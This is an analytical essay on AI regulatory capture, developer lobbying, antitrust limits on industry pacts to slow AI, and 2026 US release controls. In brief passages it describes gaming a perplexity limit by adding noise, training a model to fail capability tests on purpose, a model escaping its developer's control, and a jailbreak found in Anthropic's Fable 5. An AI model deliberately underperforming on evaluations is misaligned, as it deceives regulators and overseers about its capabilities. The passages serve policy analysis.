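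Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), written while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explains how rules that serve private interests win public support. Baptists campaign on moral grounds for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because they remove the competition for a day. As a government economist in the 1970s, Yandle had expected companies to oppose costly rules and was surprised to find that some feared losing them. A computation threshold is the kind of simple, uniform rule that Yandle concluded regulators like, because such rules are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong.

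In the AI version, people who fear a catastrophe are the Baptists and the leading developers are the bootleggers. The comparison is imperfect, since a company's founders can both sincerely fear AI and expect to profit from rules on it. It also doesn't show whether the Baptists are right, because the harm from Sunday drinking doesn't depend on who gains from a Sunday closing law.

### What would prove capture

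Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, both of Harvard, think people diagnose capture far too easily. Their introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) discusses an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railway president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission could be made useful to the railways. The letter shows only what Olney predicted, not what the commission did, but scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission.

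Carpenter and Moss make the same complaint about economists who find that a rule hurt small firms most and conclude that somebody designed it to. In one case, large textile companies stopped asking for changes to a limit on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but the rule might also have lasted because the public liked it or because American laws are hard to change.

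A convincing case that an industry has captured its regulator needs a clear account of what would serve the public, a policy that departs from it, and evidence that industry pressure caused the departure. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss admit that probably no case meets this standard without controversy, and that even the Civil Aeronautics Board only comes close. No federal licence for AI exists yet, so nobody can show that the industry has captured one, but letters, donations and draft bills can show what companies tried to get.

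In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, where a rule leaves the public worse off than having no rule, from weak capture, where it does some good but less than it could. Suppose a licence prevents $10 billion of expected harm a year. Because incumbents shaped its tests, the licence costs the public $3 billion a year in higher prices and lost products, instead of the $1 billion it would cost with better tests. This is weak capture, because the public gains $7 billion a year compared with having no licence but loses $2 billion compared with having a better one. The remedy is to fix the tests, and abolishing the licence would make sense only if its cost rose above $10 billion a year.

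### From Altman's licence to the "DMV for AI"

Serious debate over AI licensing began on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee. He said he would create an agency that licensed AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also asked for independent audits and said he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects.

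Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in June that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They argued that training was getting cheaper so quickly that no government could stop capable models from spreading. They also argued that concentration would be a danger in itself, because a flaw in one widely used model would affect every product built on it. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in July that a strict safety requirement would lead to restricted access, because a developer cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a general-purpose model. He warned that the few people with full access would then gain power over everyone else, and he wanted governments to regulate uses of AI instead of its development.

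Kapoor and Narayanan were largely right about the spread of models, since the best open-weight models now trail the leading models by only months. That weakens the case for using a licence to contain AI, but also the fear that a licence would give a few companies lasting control. Howard's argument has held up better. It applies to any rule that makes developers prove in advance that a general model is safe, even one that exempts small companies.

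In May 2025, two years after his first testimony, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. If he had wanted licensing to keep rivals out, he stopped asking for it just as OpenAI became rich enough to comply easily. But a president hostile to regulation had taken office by then, so Altman may have adapted to what was politically possible.

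David Sacks called the testing system proposed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei a "DMV for AI", and in August 2026 he accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. As Kahn summarises the charge, Anthropic was using fear of AI to win rules that only it could easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source rivals. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing.

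The text of Amodei's proposal mostly supports him on this point. Its revenue and spending thresholds would normally exempt new companies, and Google and OpenAI could comply as easily as Anthropic. But start-ups could still suffer indirectly. If the tests stopped a large company from releasing an open-weight model, every small firm that planned to build on that model would lose it too. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks, but a bill could do this well or badly.

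Sacks and Amodei both have interests in the outcome, since Sacks is a technology investor and Amodei runs one of the companies the rules would cover. Timothy Noah took a third position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), arguing that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not write the rules.

### Two studies of influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts about which kind of regulatory capture they feared. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and foundations, mostly in the United States. None of the people approached worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and rarely disagreed.

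Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on the use of policy to affect competition, and two of those experts played it down. One said that developers had no reason to want regulatory barriers yet, because their products were not yet commercially successful. The other said that such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

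The first of those reasons no longer holds. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, so it now has a large business to protect. The other reason still holds for the leading models but not for narrow tools, where compliance could cost more than development. A former congressional staffer said that large companies could use the rules against rivals by writing their own existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

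The experts were more united on how companies exert influence than on what they want.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by promoting a company's own safety policy as the model for a law | 15 |
| Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
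| Intellectual or social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The sample is small and not random, and the interviews took place before Congress had a serious licensing bill. The interviews show what informed outsiders expected in early 2024, and companies may behave differently when a real licence is available.

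In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked at news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hype, and searched for them in 100 articles. The researchers had already collected 25 of the articles because they concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. The team found 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters stories.

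Again, the evidence points mainly towards weak rules. In 49 of the articles, someone justified the company's conduct, most often by saying that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15). None of the 11 common justifications was that AI is dangerous and therefore needs a licence. Some of the listed mechanisms could exclude rivals, such as using a dominant position to set an industry's standards, but none of these was among the ten most frequent.

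The total of 249 is a poor measure of how much capture there is. Birhane and colleagues count attempts at influence and even suspected breaches of copyright or privacy law, most of which would fall well short of capture by Carpenter and Moss's test. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the collected articles but only 3% of the Reuters stories. Two people read each article. Before discussing it, they had picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that any of these mechanisms changed a law.

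### What companies have lobbied for

Companies hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. The researchers add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive of it in private. For example, a month after Altman's first testimony, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk by default.

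California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was a good test of what the companies wanted, because it would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models and spared nearly all newcomers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked the legislature to drop a planned state agency and limit the state's power to enforce the bill before harm occurred, and after amendments it said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. These responses are what we would expect from companies that want to avoid duties, but some of them might still welcome a law that put heavier burdens on their rivals.

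Incumbents are funding both sides of the political fight over AI rules, which makes it hard to treat the industry as having one view that a regulator could adopt. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

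Anthropic's position became less clear in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill the company had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

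The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill use similar figures for deaths and damage, but the Act lets the commerce secretary suspend a model by order and requires inspectors to hold a federal licence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that under the draft, the government would have to persuade a court first and evaluators would only have to register. The draft would also override some state laws. American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic had urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law to replace them. The two positions are therefore consistent only if the draft is rigorous.

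Many safety advocates criticized Anthropic's draft AI bill. Shakeel Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft put the company's business interests first and could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the company had turned its published ideas into legal language because congressional offices wanted to see them, and that the draft left out some things the company would like in a final law. Mowshowitz was not persuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company that circulates a bill is in effect asking for what the bill contains. Anthropic told Stanciuc that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

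Little in the draft would keep new companies out of the market. Overriding state laws would mostly relieve Anthropic and its largest rivals, because California's main requirements already exempt small developers. Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting rules too strict for anyone else to follow. Two months later, its critics had stronger evidence for the opposite charge, that it wanted rules too weak to stop a dangerous model.

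| Position | Effect on leading developers | Effect on newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Altman asks for a licence, 2023 | Need permission for the most capable models | Need the same permission to catch up |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose SB 1047, 2024 | Avoid new safety duties | Little direct effect, since the bill spared cheaper models |
| Altman opposes approval before release, 2025 | No wait for approval | No wait for approval |
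| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Outside tests, and a possible block on release | Exempt until they are large |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A block on release becomes harder to impose | Little direct effect |

Only the licence Altman proposed in 2023 would have created a new barrier for newcomers, and he later turned against the idea. These positions are better explained by a desire for light rules than by a plan to exclude rivals. That could change if a licence became inevitable, because a company that had failed to prevent it would still want a say in who qualifies.

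### When a self-interested proposal is sound

A company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. Kahn points out that big restaurant chains can follow food safety rules more easily than small ones, but that the public is still better off with the rules. The same is true of AI tests if they catch dangerous models. If a critic shows that Anthropic would gain from a proposal, that is a reason to read it closely, but the critic still has to show that a different rule would serve the public better.

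The strictest proposals for AI come from Aguirre's non-profit and Senator Sanders, and neither sells AI models. Their support makes it unlikely that the idea of licensing began as a scheme by incumbents, though it doesn't show that the proposals are wise.

Companies can gain control of a field even without a regulator. If no law sets a standard for safety testing, developers' voluntary policies become the standard, and officials later copy them because nothing else exists. Companies also decide what to reveal about their models, and they supply computing power that academic researchers need. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid change, concentrated resources and the industry's superior knowledge as conditions that make capture more likely. All three exist in AI today and would remain if a licensing law were rejected or repealed.

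An accusation of capture can itself be a lobbying tactic. The LessWrong post *Reverse regulatory capture* uses its title for cases in which industry interests make the accusation to block regulation. In Boston, claims that the taxi trade had captured its regulators helped justify looser rules for ride-hailing companies, according to a 2021 study by L. Adler that Wei and colleagues cite. The regulators may well have been too close to the taxi trade, but those who benefited from saying so included the ride-hailing companies, the next large companies in the market.

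### Safeguards

A regulator with its own money and experts depends less on what companies tell it. The source of the money matters as much as the amount. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could still replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one. A charge fixed by law, such as the levy on revenue in California's proposed ballot initiative, avoids this problem because a company can't withhold it from a regulator it dislikes. Private regulators could reduce the public cost of oversight. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) suggests that a government might then oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but warns that the regulators could help their clients cheat.

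Limits on officials moving between the agency and industry are harder to get right. Officials who hope to work for a developer may go easy on it, but qualified testers are scarce and well paid. If an agency barred its testers from the industry for two years after they left, each could lose up to €850,000 in pay, based on the top salary Anthropic has advertised, and many would never join the agency. A narrower rule would bar former officials only from working for companies whose models they had judged.

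Rules on ownership would have fewer drawbacks, because an agency can require its staff to sell their shares in companies without losing their expertise. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of people moving between government and industry, and in four of them a serving official still held a stake in a company.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. But transparency would at least make accusations of capture easier to test. A licensing agency could publish each applicant's size, how long the application took, how often the agency asked for more evidence, and whether it approved the model. If small companies waited twice as long as large ones for decisions on similar models, researchers could see the difference within a year or two. The agency would have to keep some test results secret because they could help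 people build weapons, but it could give its reasons in general terms.

Smaller firms should have a say when officials draft the rules, because the first draft tends to determine what people argue about later. But it's hard to know who speaks for these firms. Large companies often dominate trade associations, and Birhane and colleagues list recruiting small businesses to oppose a policy as one mechanism of capture. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that ACT, which presents itself as a voice for small technology firms, got more than half of its funding from Apple. An agency could ask every group that comments on a rule to name its main funders.

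Even independent start-ups don't always want what the public needs. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act in 2023, the French start-up Mistral lobbied for an exemption that would have covered its own models, helped by Cédric O, a former French minister who had become its adviser and shareholder. Small firms can warn officials when a safety test costs too much or suits only one company's methods. They are less likely to object when a test is too easy, so consumer groups and independent scientists also need to be involved.

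## Agreements among leading developers to slow down

Leading developers could slow AI progress without a licence or a legal cap by agreeing to improve their models more slowly. Several discussed this publicly in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. Such an agreement may be illegal in the United States because it weakens the pressure on companies to improve their products.

### Why a safety purpose may not be enough

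Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm. But courts condemn a few kinds automatically, or "per se", including agreements to restrict output, without considering the companies' reasons. Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), published in the online journal Lawfare, that a pact to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

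Suppose each of four developers spends $20 billion a year to improve its models. If only one halves its spending, it saves $10 billion but may lose far more in sales as customers leave. If all four agree to halve their spending, each saves $10 billion and customers have no better rival to switch to. Customers then pay the same price for models that improve more slowly, and the developers gain whether or not they sincerely fear AI.

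Governments have acted against agreements of this kind before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology. AI developers that agree on common safety standards could similarly hold back protections for the public if none of them does more than the standards require.

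Developers might reply that slower progress protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials don't.

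If 30 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a pact to slow down makes each subscription worth $1 a month less, they lose $360 million in a year, which a court would triple to $1.08 billion in damages. Each member of an illegal agreement is liable for the whole sum and has no right to make the others contribute. That risk alone could keep a small developer from joining.

### Four ways to pause

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for a joint pause among developers. Testers would check leading models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and on similar models, and other developers would hear of the failure and stop similar work too. They would all resume once they met set safety thresholds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses four versions of the scheme.

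| Version | What developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though they face public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract between developers | Pausing when a member's model fails | High, because courts may condemn it automatically |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help the defence |
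| Legal requirement | Obeying the law | None |

A voluntary pause is legally safe but probably wouldn't last, because a company that stops alone loses its lead to a competitor. A pact needs firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, and Felstead points out that these features would also prove to a court that an agreement existed. Ordinary cartels often collapse because members cheat in secret. Inspectors inside every company would make a pact much more stable. Safety requires that stability, but it would hurt customers if the pact's real purpose were profit.

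A limit imposed by statute avoids the antitrust problem because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. Tacit approval from officials is not enough to make a scheme lawful, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), a case about oil companies. But a law that fixed every developer's pace could still hurt newcomers by protecting today's leaders as effectively as a cartel would, and nobody could bring an antitrust suit against a company for obeying it.

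### From a call for a pause to a lawsuit

By late June 2026 Anthropic had called for the option of a coordinated pause, in an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. The company expected to slow down or temporarily stop if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Under the essay's conditions, several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to check that the others had stopped.

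On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He did not ask them to halt training, and he expected progress to "still seem fast". He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably that day.

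Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Trump administration has also described AI companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat is whatever protects a company's profits from rivals. Law360 reported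 that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which goes much further than the waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. But some senators supported an exemption and had tried to attach one to defence legislation, as Gold (2026) reported on 17 September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

The charge that such agreements would give leading developers a "moat" has some basis. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the race whose speed it wants to help set. If every leading developer slows by the same proportion, their order stays the same. Amodei's essay presents this as a benefit, arguing that pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

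On 18 September four subscribers to AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that a slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable, and seek triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. Their evidence is public statements and press reports. They say that Amodei's essay was an offer that the other companies accepted, and that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they might be breaking the law.

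The plaintiffs don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they may not need to. They will probably have more trouble proving an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to set out facts that plausibly suggest one, and executives who praise a rival's essay may not have committed their companies to anything. Lehane's statement is better evidence of contact, but the companies might have been working on safety tests instead of the pace of development. The plaintiffs would also struggle to measure their loss if models kept improving quickly. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of this by early December 2026.

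The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, and would have little chance of stopping them. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways could campaign together for laws that hurt the trucking industry. AI developers may therefore lobby jointly for a law that slows all of them, even where agreeing among themselves to slow down would be illegal.

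### Whether developers need an exemption

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, opposes an antitrust exemption in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argues that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that a cartel would escape the usual pressure of liability. If one developer sells a dangerous product, lawsuits and nervous investors should hurt it and help a more careful rival. Teachout also objects to a special AI regulator and to overriding state laws. She wants many enforcers, including state attorneys general and private citizens, so that others can still enforce the law if the industry captures the federal government.

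Her point about sharing information is strong, and people on the other side largely accept it. Felstead's 2025 paper concludes that most joint testing and incident reporting would probably survive a legal challenge. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models that year without an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also sees more room for joint safety work under current law than the waiver debate suggests.

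Teachout's confidence in liability is less convincing. She expects investors to avoid a company whose chief executive warns of catastrophe, but at the time Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Karpf notes, describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Also, no developer could pay for the damage from a full-scale catastrophe.

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). They propose their own structure for safety talks as a stopgap until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Under their proposal, rivals could meet about safety but would not get the general protection that could also cover a deal on prices or release dates.

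Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, but many wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies. For example, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so their views may not represent the whole profession.

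Guidance would not have stopped *Buist*, because the agencies cannot prevent private plaintiffs from suing. Felstead therefore suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts judge registered research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act does not protect agreements to restrict output, so he would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific risk, if companies agree on them through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process".

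### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text.

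To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

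It would be hard to tie a model's perplexity to human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were already worse than even small language models at predicting the next word. Somebody would have to decide which perplexity corresponds to which danger, and the companies with the most data on both would heavily influence that decision.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in an article that also disclosed how much computation Anthropic's models used. He published the company's perplexity results and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The evidence supports his point about capability, since OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-4.5 on capability tests despite predicting text less well.

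A perplexity limit would first restrict whichever developer was best at pretraining. OpenAI has recently made fast progress in pretraining, so its own proposal might restrict it. But like a cap on pretraining alone, the limit would favour companies with many practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A newcomer whose only advantage was an excellent pretraining method would lose that advantage, while incumbents would keep their other advantages.

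A developer could also easily game a perplexity measurement by adding noise. Suppose the reported probabilities are 80% the model's own prediction and 20% spread evenly over every possible word. The probability of a typical correct word falls by about a fifth, which raises perplexity by about 25%. The most likely word stays the same, so a user who always takes it gets the same answers as before. In a 2020 paper on how models improve with scale, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computation cuts the logarithm of perplexity by about 11%. For a model with a perplexity of 7, the noise would therefore hide the improvement from roughly ten times as much computation.

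An inspector who could examine the model itself would find the noise, but one who saw only its reported probabilities might not. Developers could also leave text similar to the test text out of training. Or they could report results for a finished chatbot, since the later stages of training often make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Any company could use these tricks, but large ones have more models and internal systems in which to hide the better version.

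A limit based on capability tests, such as the combined index that Anthropic uses, would include the gains from reinforcement learning. It would restrict the developer with the most capable finished model and leave newcomers free to catch up by any method. But a developer could train a model to fail the tests on purpose, and someone would have to keep writing harder ones. Any limit, whatever it measures, gives companies a reason to make their models look less capable than they are. The "embedded evaluators" in Amodei's plan, with access much like an employee's, probably matter more than whether the limit uses perplexity or capability tests.

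OpenAI's proposal also has the same legal problem as any other pact among developers. Unless Congress or an agency with the authority turned the limits into binding rules, they would be an agreement among rivals to limit how good their products can become.

### Limiting the advantage to participants

The effect of a slowdown on competition depends mostly on who has to follow it. Suppose the leaders gain 10 points a year on some scale of capability, and a newcomer is 10 points behind but gaining just as fast. If the leaders agree to gain only 5 points a year and the newcomer doesn't join them, it catches up in two years. If the limit applies to everyone, the newcomer stays 10 points behind. A private pact can therefore help outsiders catch up, which gives its members a strong reason to ask the government to impose the same limit on everyone else.

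The government could set the terms of a slowdown from the start. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation that includes limits on the speed of AI-driven AI research and on the overall pace of progress. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly treats pacing as control over when AI above a given capability appears in a country. Courts and voters could challenge such rules, unlike a private agreement they don't know about.

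To protect newcomers, a law could apply only above a set level of capability, leaving smaller developers free to advance until they reached it. Some people would resist this because, as Anthropic warned in its June essay, a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Lawmakers have to choose to some extent between protecting newcomers and avoiding this risk, because the exemption would help careful and reckless newcomers alike.

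Companies could instead publish an agreement that ends on a fixed date. Six of them signed a White House accord on 29 September, with voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The terms were public, so rivals and customers could see what the companies had promised. But the accord was hardly a slowdown. Basu summed up its message as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

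The Defense Production Act may offer a stronger model. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. An official must chair the meetings that draft an agreement and keep a full transcript, and each agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether the act could cover an agreement to slow AI development, because it is meant to help companies provide for national defence, and a court might not accept that making less of something qualifies.

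An end date removes only part of the members' advantage. Companies with the most chips could keep running experiments during a pause on releases, as they could under a compute cap, and then release much better models when the pause ended. A fair agreement would have to cover research as well as releases, or require members to publish the safety methods they developed during the pause.

Smaller developers and the public could also join the talks, for the same reasons that they need a say in licensing rules. But any developer that joins an unlawful pact is liable for all the damages, so small firms would be safer commenting on published drafts than signing an agreement. Consumer groups and independent scientists face less legal risk because they don't sell competing products.

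Small developers may gain more from permission to cooperate with each other. Under guidelines issued in 2000 and withdrawn in December 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies presumed that most collaborations were lawful if the members' combined market share was 20% or less. By recent estimates, OpenAI alone would have exceeded that limit. Ten start-ups with 1% each would have qualified, and could have split the cost of the safety tests that each now has to pay for alone.

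## Government approval of releases in the United States in 2026

No US law in 2026 required AI developers to get permission before releasing a model. But in June, federal officials barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, which took the models off the market for everyone. Officials also individually approved the first companies to use OpenAI's next model. They had no published criteria for either decision.

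### Selected access and the June order

The restrictions began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to offer it to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to chosen organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. This is selected access, in which a developer or a government picks who may use a model. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, and federal agencies were among those rushing to get Mythos, which they had to ask Anthropic for.

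Officials disagreed about how to respond. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested a licence modelled on the FDA's approval of medicines. President Trump planned to sign a milder executive order on 21 May, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks had phoned him that morning, reportedly to pass on industry fears that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing. The draft would have given the government 90 days' access to a new model, which the version Trump signed on 2 June cut to 30.

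Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though summaries of the order often describe them as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves.

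### Who lost access, and when it returned

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

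Despite that approval, Anthropic received an export control order three days later, on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as requiring "an individually-validated license" before any foreign national could use either model. Export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept selling its older ones.

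Officials gave more than one reason. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. Anthropic understood the problem to be a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon researchers had found in Fable. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), there was also concern that Mythos had reached a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. But an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

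The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could also produce the exploit. These are a company's tests of its own product, and the Commerce Department has not published its evidence. But if the tests are right, the government removed Fable from the market for something rival models could also do.

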